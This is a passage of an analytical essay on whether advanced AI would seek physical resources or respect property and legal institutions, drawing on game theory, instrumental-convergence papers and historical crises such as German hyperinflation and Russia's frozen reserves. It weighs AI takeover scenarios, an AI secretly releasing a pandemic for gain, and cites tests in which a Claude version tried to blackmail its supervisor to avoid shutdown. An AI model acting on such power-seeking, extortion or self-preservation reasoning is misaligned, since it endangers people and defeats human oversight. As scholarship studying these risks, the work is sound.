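| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
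|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AIs do better by attacking, whatever the humans do. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if the humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the humans do not. The same holds for the humans. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

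A peace treaty would not stop the two sides from attacking each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to punish the breach. Promising AIs that nobody will switch them off would not help much either. To keep the peace, the promise would have to be worth more than 1,000 to the AIs while leaving humans with more than 3,000. That is possible if the winner of a one-sided attack gets 5,000 to share out, but not if the winner gets 3,999. Humans would also always be tempted to break the promise, because everything it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share.

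Salib and Goldstein argue that ordinary contracts work better. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If both sides keep the deal, each gets a payoff of 3. Without a court, a side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing in return gets 5, so neither trusts the other and each gets 1. With a court that awards damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the deal.

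Each trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from an attack, but an attack ends the game, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. To make such deals, an AI needs enforceable contracts, the right to keep what it earns and the right to sue anyone who damages it. An AI that profits from these deals therefore has a reason to preserve the courts.

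Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is true only for a very patient agent. If each deal is worth *d* times as much as the one before, the total value of trading for ever is

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. The same sum applies if 1 − *d* is the chance that trade breaks down after each deal. With one deal a day, an AI that saw more than about a 20% chance each year of trade coming to an end would do better to attack, if it expected to catch the humans unprepared. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger or growing gains from trade would make peace easier. But the argument needs trade to be both valuable and durable, and AIs would doubt its durability if they expected people to cancel their rights.

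Trade also leaves each side having to guess what the other will do. If humans are about to attack, the AIs' best response is still to attack. Let *T* be each side's total gain from lasting trade and *p* the AIs' estimate of the chance that humans will choose trade. If each side chooses once and for all, trading gives the AIs pT on average, while attacking gives them 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is better when

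p > 1,000/(T − 4,000).

If *T* is 5,001, the AIs must be 99.9% sure that the humans will trade. They need to be 50% sure if *T* is 6,000, and only about 9% sure if it is 15,000. Salib and Goldstein think that law can help even without changing the payoffs, because granting AIs rights would be a visible sacrifice that signaled people's intention to trade.

### When people have nothing left to sell

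This argument works only while AIs gain from dealing with people. Salib and Goldstein think these gains could last long after AIs become better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human technician, but piloting the repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. It therefore hires people, who do not need computer chips to live. If the AI is short of energy instead, hiring people would not help, because they need energy too and the AI could do the same work with less of it. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

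In Salib and Goldstein's argument, trade with people can restrain even a united group of AIs, but only while the AIs gain from it. Assadi's argument requires the AIs to be divided, but if they are, even people who have nothing to offer could be protected. Neither argument applies if AIs act as one and no longer gain from trade.

Even where one of them applies, peace may not preserve what people own. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting and should accept any settlement that gives it more. But if the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% and the humans only 8%. A settlement that left people with 10% would be better than war for both sides, although it might take most of people's property. Assadi accepts that taking part of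 a weaker group's property can be economically rational, but he thinks taking everything rarely is.

### Upholding the law and breaking it

An owner who wants property law to survive may still want to break it. In a reply to Barnett, a commenter supposes that an AI could double its expected wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, even allowing for a 40% chance of getting caught. An AI that wants paperclips might then get more by owning property and starting a pandemic than by owning property alone. Barnett draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that wars between rational opponents come from failures to bargain, because there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to war. The commenter answers that the settlement here would be extortion, with people paying the AI not to release the disease, and that another AI could then make the same threat. The commenter also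 thinks that human societies rely heavily on most people's wish to fit in, which AIs may not share.

This objection seems stronger than Barnett's reply. Someone who lives off dividends benefits from courts that punish fraud, but would also benefit from committing a fraud that nobody discovers. Fear of becoming the next victim would not deter them, because a secret theft sets no precedent. The view is therefore a much more reliable guide to whether an AI with property would oppose open attacks on the legal system than to whether it would be honest.

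An AI could also turn wealth into power lawfully. If it depended on courts and legislatures, it would have a reason to influence them, and Salib and Goldstein note that it could use its earnings to buy influence, weapons or more computing power. They would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous to people, and they would not grant it rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself. Such conditions are needed because preserving an institution and gaining control of it can require many of the same steps.

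### Would human property claims outlast advanced AI?

Around the start of 2026, the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* set off a dispute over whether human property would survive advanced AI. In it, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that, without heavy worldwide taxes on capital, full automation would eventually leave almost everything in the hands of the people who were richest when it arrived, or their heirs. They explain that capital has so far needed workers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as capital piles up, its returns fall and wages rise. If robots could do all the work, investors could keep earning high returns indefinitely, and those who saved most would pull further ahead.

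That forecast assumes that the legal claims of today's shareholders will still give their holders control of the machines generations from now. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists this among the essay's unstated assumptions, along with humans remaining the main owners of capital. He also finds it odd to take secure property for granted in an essay that recommends taxing wealth heavily. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares the idea to writing a claim of ownership in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that property has not survived changes this large in the past.

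The researcher Jan Kulveit describes the belief as a second stage of denial. People first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable, and then that their shares in AI companies will be. In Kulveit's view, as Zvi reports it, people's share of capital, their capacity for violence and their power to make threats would all go to zero. They would then lose control of the state, which enforces their claims. Beren Millidge had already argued in a 2025 essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, that owning capital would not keep people in charge.

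These criticisms apply to Trammell and Patel, who simply assume that property will last. They do not refute Assadi, who agrees that property has no natural protection and tries to identify who would have a motive to protect it. Trammell and Patel could not adopt his argument without giving up part of their forecast. Assadi's AIs defend property because they own some, and if AIs own capital, the heirs of today's rich will not own all of it.

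Zvi makes a related objection to Assadi. He argues that AIs will find it very difficult to do business if they cannot own property, but will end up with nearly all of it if they can, because they will be better investors than people. Suppose people began with 99% of the world's capital and their holdings grew by 3% a year while the AIs' grew by 10%. The AIs would own half of the capital after about 70 years without stealing anything. Assadi accepts that AIs will probably come to own most property, and he sees no reason for people to fight a war over it, though he grants that some AIs might still start one. Zvi expects that if people were not losing their wealth fast enough, AIs would eventually join together to take it while still respecting one another's claims.

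Even without such a seizure, "preserving" institutions can mean very different outcomes. In the 70-year example, the people's holdings would have grown about eightfold, so if prices held steady, they could buy more food, medicine and machinery than before. But they would have much less say over anything that goes to the highest bidder, such as the best land or a controlling stake in a company, and possibly over the laws that protected their property.

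## The view that no general ranking of resources can be predicted

Proponents of the physical view predict that a powerful AI system would ultimately seek matter and energy, while Assadi and others expect it to value property and the institutions that uphold it. Several philosophers doubt that anyone can make either prediction without knowing more about the system's goals and circumstances. Most of them accept that some things are useful for many purposes, but they object that we can infer little from this about what an agent would choose when it has to give up one useful thing for another.

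### Three senses of power

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that the usual case for power-seeking runs together three meanings of "power".

Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, such as money, lithium, oxygen and other people's work. The President of the United States has a lot of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons would not count, however useful the moon was to its owner. Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve one particular goal even if circumstances change. Goal agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals. Observers have to consider this kind of power when they don't know what an agent wants. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a definition close to goal agnostic power and gives "money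 is power" as an example.

Levinstein and Rushing think that a capable agent will predictably seek goal-robust power. They imagine two people going to the airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi. If the bus runs, both arrive, but if it breaks down, only the traveller with the money can still get there. Her advantage is that her plan survives a breakdown, and the money matters only because it lets her change the plan. If her bank had blocked her card that morning, the money would not have helped, and she would have been better off with a bicycle.

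What makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal. Money helps with most goals, but not much with becoming a Catholic monk. It also depends on the agent's abilities, since a car is a more reliable way to get to work for someone who can drive. And it depends on what else the agent could be doing. Levinstein and Rushing describe a great mathematician who would cross the street for $10 million but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. They add that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president.

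Levinstein and Rushing apply this to the AI system that wants digits of pi. The physical view suggests that it would try to capture silicon production and chip factories. They point out that it might instead ask what it would need to have plenty of computing power far into the future. One answer is an economy that can make chips, improve their design and recover from disasters. The system might then care more about keeping that economy healthy than about owning any part of it. This would give it a reason to preserve institutions even if it had no property.

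The same reasoning could lead a system to seize the factories, because an economy run by people who might switch the system off is not a robust source of computing power. Levinstein and Rushing accept that takeover might be the best plan for a system that saw people as a threat, or that needed large amounts of a material that people also need. They call their position "power-seeking agnosticism", but they still estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

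### Options without a ranking

Tarsney explains more precisely when ignorance about goals prevents a prediction. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in possible outcomes. Each choice gives the agent access to certain lotteries, which are ways of distributing probability among the outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

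Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving it a random utility function, which scores each outcome between 0 and 1. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of scores is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected score.

Some of the results support instrumental convergence. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first option. If the first option extends the second's range in every direction, so that the agent can do at least slightly better whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or compute could have this effect, though he admits it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to treat any resource as useful for every end.

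But these results only compare having more of a resource with having less of it, not one resource with another. Tarsney notes that most real choices involve giving something up. He proves that options cannot be completely ranked so that a random agent always tends towards the higher-ranked one.

The pair of options in his proof can be adapted to a choice between money and hardware. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each with a 1/4 chance if an AI system does nothing. If the system keeps its money, it can pay people to prevent any one outcome, leaving the others with a 1/3 chance each. If it spends the money on hardware, it can work towards any one outcome, raising its chance to 1/2 and leaving the others with 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected score that two kinds of agent can get from each option:

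| Agent | Keeps the money | Buys the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, three score 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent has only one outcome to fear, so it keeps the money and prevents that outcome. The hard-to-please agent has only one outcome to hope for, so it buys the hardware. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which option a system would probably choose. (The example would work just as well with the labels swapped, since nothing about money makes it especially good for preventing things.)

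Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose a third option in the example gave the system a 97% chance of whichever outcome it chose and a 1% chance of each of the others. The hard-to-please agent's expected score would rise to 0.97, nearly twice what it could get from the hardware. But the easy-to-please agent would get 0.99, slightly less than it gets by keeping its money. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they had to give up a lot to seek it or their prospects were already very good. If AI systems operate in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything like total control, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting their behavior.

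Even the stronger prediction is about control rather than particular resources. It implies that many agents would take near-total control if they had the chance, but it leaves open whether they would try to get it by becoming rich or by building machines.

### What random desires would favour

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. He then asks what a perfectly rational agent would tend to pursue if its desires were chosen at random.

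Under Gallow's assumptions, an agent facing a single choice between two options is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are. Gallow assumes that no possible world is expected to please the agent more than any other, that a world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by it, and that knowing how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. This result covers only one-off decisions, and resources are useful mainly because of the decisions they allow later, so it counts less against a ranking of resources than it first seems to.

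When there are later decisions, Gallow does find some biases, including one towards choices that leave more options open. In his example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent's liking for each is drawn from the same distribution. The agent takes the first prize only if it prefers that one to the other nine, which happens one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten.

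Someone who holds money can still buy computers later, whereas someone who has bought specialised computers may struggle to sell them. Gallow's result therefore implies that money has some advantage as long as sellers accept it. But he warns that a bias towards choices that *may* lead to more choices is not a bias towards safety. If an agent is offered the chance to play Russian roulette, and gets the same offer again each time it survives, randomly chosen desires will often favour playing, because declining ends the game and leaves no further choices. Savings in an unstable currency are similar, since they keep many options open if the currency lasts and very few if it doesn't.

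Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards preserving the agent's own desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. The biases he does find may be slight. He writes that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are still very unlikely to choose it.

Tarsney finds cases in which nearly every agent chooses more power, while Gallow finds none, because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes and Gallow's can also care about how they get there. An agent that wants to calculate pi might dislike taking time off to seize resources, even if this would let it calculate more digits later. Tarsney accepts that such preferences would rule out certainty that an agent will seek power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no reason to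 think it more likely to dislike power than to like it, so there could still be a general tendency towards power.

### From usefulness to catastrophe

Thorstad divides the thesis of instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that, for a wide range of goals and situations, certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently remove humanity from power in an existential catastrophe.

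Even the weakest claim needs some defence. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments require an account of what it means to promote a goal. Goal Pursuit needs a further argument because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad made this point when he said he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also needs an argument about how far agents will go, since Thorstad, like most people, hopes to be paid every month, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

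Some defenders of the argument accept much of this. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that people often leave instrumental convergence "too amorphous" and that he did so himself. He now compares an agent's best "rogue" option, one that seeks power in a harmful and unintended way, with its best alternative. In his example, an employee could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life and wants the money, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid failing.

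Institutions affect most of these considerations. Police and auditors make failure more likely, an enforceable employment contract makes the job worth keeping, and the stolen money is worth little if no bank will take it. Carlsmith thinks that only a very weak form of convergence is needed if an AI system could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system would be unlikely to fail, and it could probably find a method it didn't object to. He thinks the argument is much less clear if the system lacks that advantage.

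In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, whereas shutdown is a single state. They prove that, however the states are valued, at least as many ways of shuffling those values among the states favour entering a room as favour shutting down. They conjecture that optimal agents would therefore tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

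Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, people can remove the danger by offering them a Dreamland. If they would not, because a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

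Any ranking of resources by their number of uses would have the same problem. Money looks more powerful than computers if a model counts each thing money can buy as a separate use but counts running programs as one use. Counting each program separately would reverse the order.

Thorstad also denies that we can infer much about a real agent's values from the number of possible values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but adding crimes to that list doesn't make them more likely to commit one. He thinks training could give AI systems similarly reliable values, and he notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. That is weak evidence, since a system's answer may not match its behaviour. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite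 tests in which leading models behaved much worse, including cases where a version of Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assuming random goals by treating people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to the system, whatever its goals. This answers Gallow's objection about how to choose a random desire, but the paper concedes that we cannot predict behaviour from an incentive's direction without knowing its size.

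### A range of goals and a range of situations

Most of these doubts are about the agent's goals, and they apply to electricity as much as to dollars. A resource's dependence on institutions matters mainly for the other half of Bostrom's condition, that the resource be useful in a wide range of situations. A currency collapse makes money less useful for nearly all goals at once, so it would be a problem for predictions even if we knew exactly how AI systems' goals were distributed.

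Gallow knows of a natural way to assign probabilities to an agent's possible desires, but of none for all the decisions it might face. So the claim that money is useful in "most" situations has no clear meaning until someone specifies which situations count and how likely each one is. Simply counting situations would not help, because anyone could list a hundred ways for a bank to fail and only one way for it to stay open.

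However, information about the situation can sometimes make up for ignorance about goals. In the example with four outcomes, suppose there is a chance *q* that the bank freezes the system's account before it can use the money, leaving each outcome with a 1/4 chance. Keeping the money then gives the easy-to-please agent an expected score of

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 3/4 = 1 − q/4.

If *q* is above 2/3, this is less than the 5/6 it would get from the hardware. The range of lotteries available with the hardware then also extends beyond the range available with money in every direction. By Tarsney's result, every agent that cares which of the outcomes occurs will buy the hardware, whatever its goals are. If instead the money is safe and the hardware has a more than 2/3 chance of stopping working for lack of parts, every such agent will keep the money.

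Uncertainty about institutions makes the ranking harder to predict, but a confident forecast about them could settle it without any knowledge of the agent's goals. We also have much better evidence about how currencies, courts and supply chains fail than about what future AI systems will want. But to predict a system's behaviour, we need to know what the system itself expects, because if it wrongly trusted its bank, it would keep its money there.

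### When developers build many agents

Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept that the tendency is weak and still think it dangerous. Tarsney himself says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Even much smaller chances could matter if developers keep building new systems.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that very capable AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's interests. If one such system were indifferent to people and left Earth without harming anyone, they argue, AI companies would go back to working on systems they could use. They also reject the idea that AI goals would be random, since companies want AI workers that promote their employers' success, often at the expense of other people. Most goals also require scarce resources such as computing power.

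Cappelen and colleagues concede in their reply to critics that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if we are totally ignorant of an AI system's goals. They suggest strengthening the arguments by assuming more about the system's environment. If people constantly replaced AI systems with better models, took what the systems produced and frustrated most of their goals, a desire for power or survival would be more likely to end in catastrophe. These assumptions restore the prediction by narrowing the range of situations it covers. They add that, for their purposes, convergence needs to lower the probability of successful alignment by only a few percentage points.

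The argument from numbers depends on how different the systems are. Suppose each has a 2% chance of having goals that would lead it to seek dangerous amounts of power. If 100 systems have independent goals, the chance that at least one has such goals is about 87%. If the 100 consist of five groups of identical copies, there are only five independent chances and the probability falls to about 10%, although a bad result would then affect twenty systems at once. AI companies often run many copies of the same model, so the number of systems in use may be much larger than the number of independent chances.

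Building more agents doesn't produce a ranking of resources either. If their goals varied, some would prefer money and others hardware, in proportions that depended on how developers trained them. Institutions would also affect which agents lasted. After a banking collapse, agents that held only deposits could no longer pay for electricity, so most of those still running would have held something else, even if few had planned for a collapse.

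## Money and legal claims when currencies, laws and states fail

In the crises of the past century, money sometimes outlasted the state that issued it, and new governments sometimes took land and factories first. History therefore does not clearly support the physical view, even though money and legal claims seem the most fragile resources because they work only as long as other people honour them.

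### Creditors and debtors in the German hyperinflation

The inflation that wiped out German bank deposits between 1919 and 1923 benefited anyone who owed marks, at their creditors' expense. The biggest debtor was the German state, whose war debt of about 154 billion marks was worth roughly 15 pre-war pfennigs by November 1923.

Firms with debts gained too. Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation*, used newly digitised records on the whole economy and individual companies. They found that inflation greatly reduced the real burden of debt and the number of bankruptcies. Firms that owed more in marks at the start had a larger fall in interest costs, better-performing shares and more employees than other firms.

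A simple example shows why. If a firm's machines are worth *A* in the old money, it owes *D* marks, and prices rise by a factor of *P*, its owners' stake is

E = A − D/P.

Suppose two firms each have machines worth 100, and one owes 60 while the other owes 20. If prices rise tenfold and the machines keep their real value, the debts shrink in real terms to 6 and 2, leaving the lenders with a tenth of what they lent. The owners' stake rises from 40 to 94 in the first firm, but only from 80 to 98 in the second. *Inflating Away the Debt* (2023), a summary on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, explains that this can affect jobs and output as well as wealth. A firm that was short of credit can do more once inflation has reduced the real value of its debts.

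This comparison of firms with more and less debt does not show that the average shareholder did well. For part of the inflation, shareholders did very badly. The economist Costantino Bresciani-Turroni, who was working in Berlin at the time, calculated that in late 1922 the entire share capital of the carmaker Daimler was worth only 327 of its cars. A court would still have recognized the shareholders' ownership of the factories, but hardly anyone wanted to buy the shares. Shareholders who needed money for food that winter therefore had to sell for almost nothing instead of waiting and keeping their stake.

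Creditors later recovered part of their losses. In November 1923 Germany's highest civil court ruled that debtors could not always repay old debts mark for mark in the depreciated currency. A 1925 law restored part of many old debts, generally 25% of the original gold value for mortgages and 15% for industrial bonds. Most holders of government bonds got 2.5%, with better terms for those who had held them since before the worst of the inflation. A mortgage's retained value was therefore practically zero in late 1923 and about a quarter two years later. Inflation had also nearly wiped out landlords' mortgage debts, but from 1924 they had to pay a new tax on their buildings.

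Creditors got something back partly because they could sue, vote and campaign. An AI system in their position would have needed people or companies to do this for it, though it might have avoided the losses altogether if it had seen the inflation coming. The best strategy in 1919 was to borrow marks and buy machines, but even that depended on a bank willing to lend and an enforceable contract.

### What owners recovered after nationalisation

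Inflation spared land and factories, but they are easy to nationalise because their owners can't hide them or take them abroad. How much an owner loses depends on the government. When Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, it paid the owners about £165 million. In the same period, the communist governments of Central Europe took most private firms and many houses and paid little or nothing, much as the Bolsheviks had under War Communism.

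After those governments fell in 1989, their successors made very different decisions about property seized some forty years earlier. Czechoslovakia passed laws in 1990 and 1991 that returned many buildings and businesses to their former owners or their heirs. The main law covered seizures after 25 February 1948, when the communists took power. It therefore excluded the roughly three million German speakers whose property the state had confiscated just after the war. It also excluded emigrants who had not moved back, until the Czech Constitutional Court struck out the residence requirement in 1994, though claimants still had to be citizens. In the former East Germany, people could generally reclaim what the East German state had taken, but not what the Soviet occupation had taken between 1945 and 1949. Poland never passed a general restitution law.

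Hungary mostly gave compensation instead of the property itself, and under its 1991 law the share that people recovered fell as the value of the property rose:

| Assessed value (forints) | Compensation (forints) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| 500,000 | 310,000 | 62% |
| 2,000,000 | 460,000 | 23% |
| 20,000,000 | 2,260,000 | 11% |

Even these fractions overstate what people received, because the state paid in vouchers. People could use them to buy land or shares in former state companies, but anyone who wanted cash usually had to sell the vouchers well below face value.

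An owner whose house the state seized in 1950 and returned in 1991 had no use of it for 41 years. The deed was worthless throughout that time, then fairly suddenly became worth as much as the house. In some cases the claim to a factory must have outlasted every machine in it. Such recoveries make legal claims look more durable than they do during a revolution, but an owner could hardly have planned for one. Whether a family recovered anything depended on its nationality, the date of the seizure and which side of a border the property was on. An AI system would also have had no citizenship and no heirs in the legal sense, so none of these restitution laws would have returned anything to it in its own name.

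### The frozen reserves of the Russian central bank

Many of these owners were poor or in exile, but one of the richest institutions in the world has also lost access to assets it owns. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the Group of Seven countries froze about €260 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) reports that about €210 billion of this is in the EU. Most of that is held at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels.

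A depository records who owns which bonds and shares, and passes on the payments. After the freeze, Euroclear kept collecting interest and repayments on Russia's bonds but could no longer pass the money on, so cash built up on its balance sheet. By the end of June 2026, €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet related to sanctioned Russian assets, including some assets of other Russian holders (Euroclear, *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026*, 2026). Мамаев (2026), in *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*, puts the figure at €204 billion three months later.

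The reserves still belong to Russia. At first the EU had to renew the freeze every six months by a unanimous vote, but in December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite. That month EU leaders also considered a "Reparations Loan", which would have lent the cash to Ukraine and required repayment only if Russia paid for the damage it had done. They chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead (Euroclear, *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025*, 2026). In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a further €45 billion loan, also funded by joint borrowing (Euronews, *Von der Leyen proposes €45bn loan to Ukraine backed by joint debt*, 2026). On the same day the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, said that bringing the assets into the talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will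 stay off the table*, 2026). A summit later that month ended without agreement on the loan, and the Russian assets remained in dispute (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

Russia has lost the income from the money as well as the use of it. Euroclear earned €3.6 billion in interest on the Russian assets in the first nine months of 2026, and since 2024 it has paid the EU about €8 billion of its profits from them, mainly to help Ukraine. Hungary sued to stop the first of this money from going to Ukraine's armed forces. Euractiv's *Avoirs russes gelés* reports that the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2026 because it had no jurisdiction over the decision.

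The interest amounts to about 2.4% a year. If the freeze lasted ten years at that rate and Russia then got back only the original sum, it would have about 79% of what it could have had by reinvesting the interest. But Russia can do almost nothing with the money until the freeze ends, so the value it retains is close to zero now, though it could be quite high after a peace settlement.

One reason the EU hasn't confiscated the Russian reserves is that Euroclear would still owe Russia whatever governments removed. *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (m24.ru, 2026) reports that Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, put the assets at about €185 billion and warned that transferring them could bankrupt the company. Euroclear holds more than €45 trillion for its clients, and some of them might move their assets if they thought theirs could be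 taken next. Assadi expects the same fear of setting a precedent to protect human property from AIs. That fear may have protected Russia's ownership of the reserves, but it did nothing to keep them usable, and a holder who needed the money for a war would have cared much more about being able to use it.

Russia has sought compensation through its own courts, and on 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for the central bank in its claim against Euroclear for about €200 billion. Kommersant's *Суд в Москве отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд* (2026) reports that Euroclear lost an appeal in July and another in October. Euroclear does not recognise the court's jurisdiction, and the judgment has no force under EU law. The ruling is an unusually clear case of Searle's "X counts as Y in context C", because the claim counts as a debt in Moscow but not in Brussels. The credit-rating agency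 Fitch therefore left Euroclear's rating unchanged.

In July the EU also adopted a rule that can stop Russian parties from asking courts to recognise such judgments. The central bank challenged the rule at the EU's General Court in September, according to *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (Sputnik, 2026). Герцен, in *ЦБ оспорил в суде ЕС ограничения на признание решений российских судов*, notes that Belgium's Council of State had annulled the Belgian treasury's refusal to release the assets of BCS Bank, a private Russian bank, because the wrong official had made the decision. An excluded holder can therefore still use some of the institutions that excluded it, and occasionally it wins. An AI system with no legal standing could not bring a case like this.

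Private Russian investors seem to have done better than Russia's central bank. Its head, Elvira Nabiullina, said in November 2026 that these investors had recovered most of their frozen assets, partly through substitute bonds. When a Russian company had sold a bond abroad and a Russian investor held it through Euroclear, the company could issue a replacement inside Russia and pay the investor directly. Nabiullina has an interest in making the sanctions look weak, but the method makes sense where sanctions don't separate the debtor from the creditor. It could not help the central bank recover money from the German or French governments.

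### Gold at home and gold abroad

Russia also had about 2,300 tonnes of gold when the war began, worth a little over $130 billion. It stored the gold at home, where no foreign government could freeze it. By the end of 2025, a large rise in the price of gold had taken its value above $300 billion, so on paper it did far better than Russia's interest-earning reserves, even though gold earns no interest.

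They still became harder to use. In 2022 the Group of Seven banned imports of newly exported Russian gold, and the London market stopped accepting new bars from Russian refineries. Sellers had to find buyers elsewhere, such as in the United Arab Emirates.

Much of the advantage came from the vault's location. Venezuela kept about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England, and from 2018 the bank refused to release it to Nicolás Maduro's government. English courts then spent years considering who counted as Venezuela's president. Gold in someone else's vault is much like a deposit, since the owner can get it only if the keeper agrees.

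A government can still take gold that is kept in its own country. In 1933 the United States required people to hand in most of their gold coins and bars for $20.67 an ounce, and early the next year it raised the official price to $35. People who had obeyed had therefore received about 59% of the new price. A state can protect its own bullion from this because it makes the rules and employs the guards. An AI system that hoarded gold would need human guards who stayed loyal or robot guards that kept working.

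### The Somali shilling after the state

Unlike a rule change or an exclusion, the collapse of a state can leave nobody in charge of its money. Somalia's government fell in a civil war in January 1991, and its central bank ceased to exist too, yet people went on using Somali shillings for decades. According to a standard account of paper money, people accept unbacked notes because the state takes them for taxes or forces creditors to accept them. The shilling had lost both supports, so on this account it should have become worthless.

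Luther and White, in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*, explain this through inertia. Suppose a trader can sell a chicken for a note. The chicken is worth *c* to her, the things she could buy with the note are worth *u*, and *p* is the chance that the next person will take it. In the simplest version, she accepts the note if

p × u > c.

If *u* is 20% greater than *c*, she needs to be about 83% sure that others will take it. When everyone expects others to accept shillings, *p* is close to 1 and they all have good reason to accept them, but when nobody expects it, *p* is close to 0 and the notes are worthless. Either pattern sustains itself. In Somalia, people had taken shillings the week before, which made continued acceptance the focal point. This supports Hindriks and Guala's account of institutions as equilibria, since no authority was left to impose an obligation,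 although Searle could reply that collective acceptance was what mattered all along.

Then the supply of notes began to grow, because there was nobody to stop forgers. *A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia* (Mubarak 2002) describes how rival factions issued forged notes, which met a need because the old ones were wearing out and cash was short. Warlords and businessmen had the forgeries printed abroad and shipped in. *The Monetary Mechanism of Stateless Somalia* (Luther) finds that the largest note, of 1,000 shillings, fell from 30 US cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008, but that its purchasing power eventually stabilised at about the cost of producing another one.

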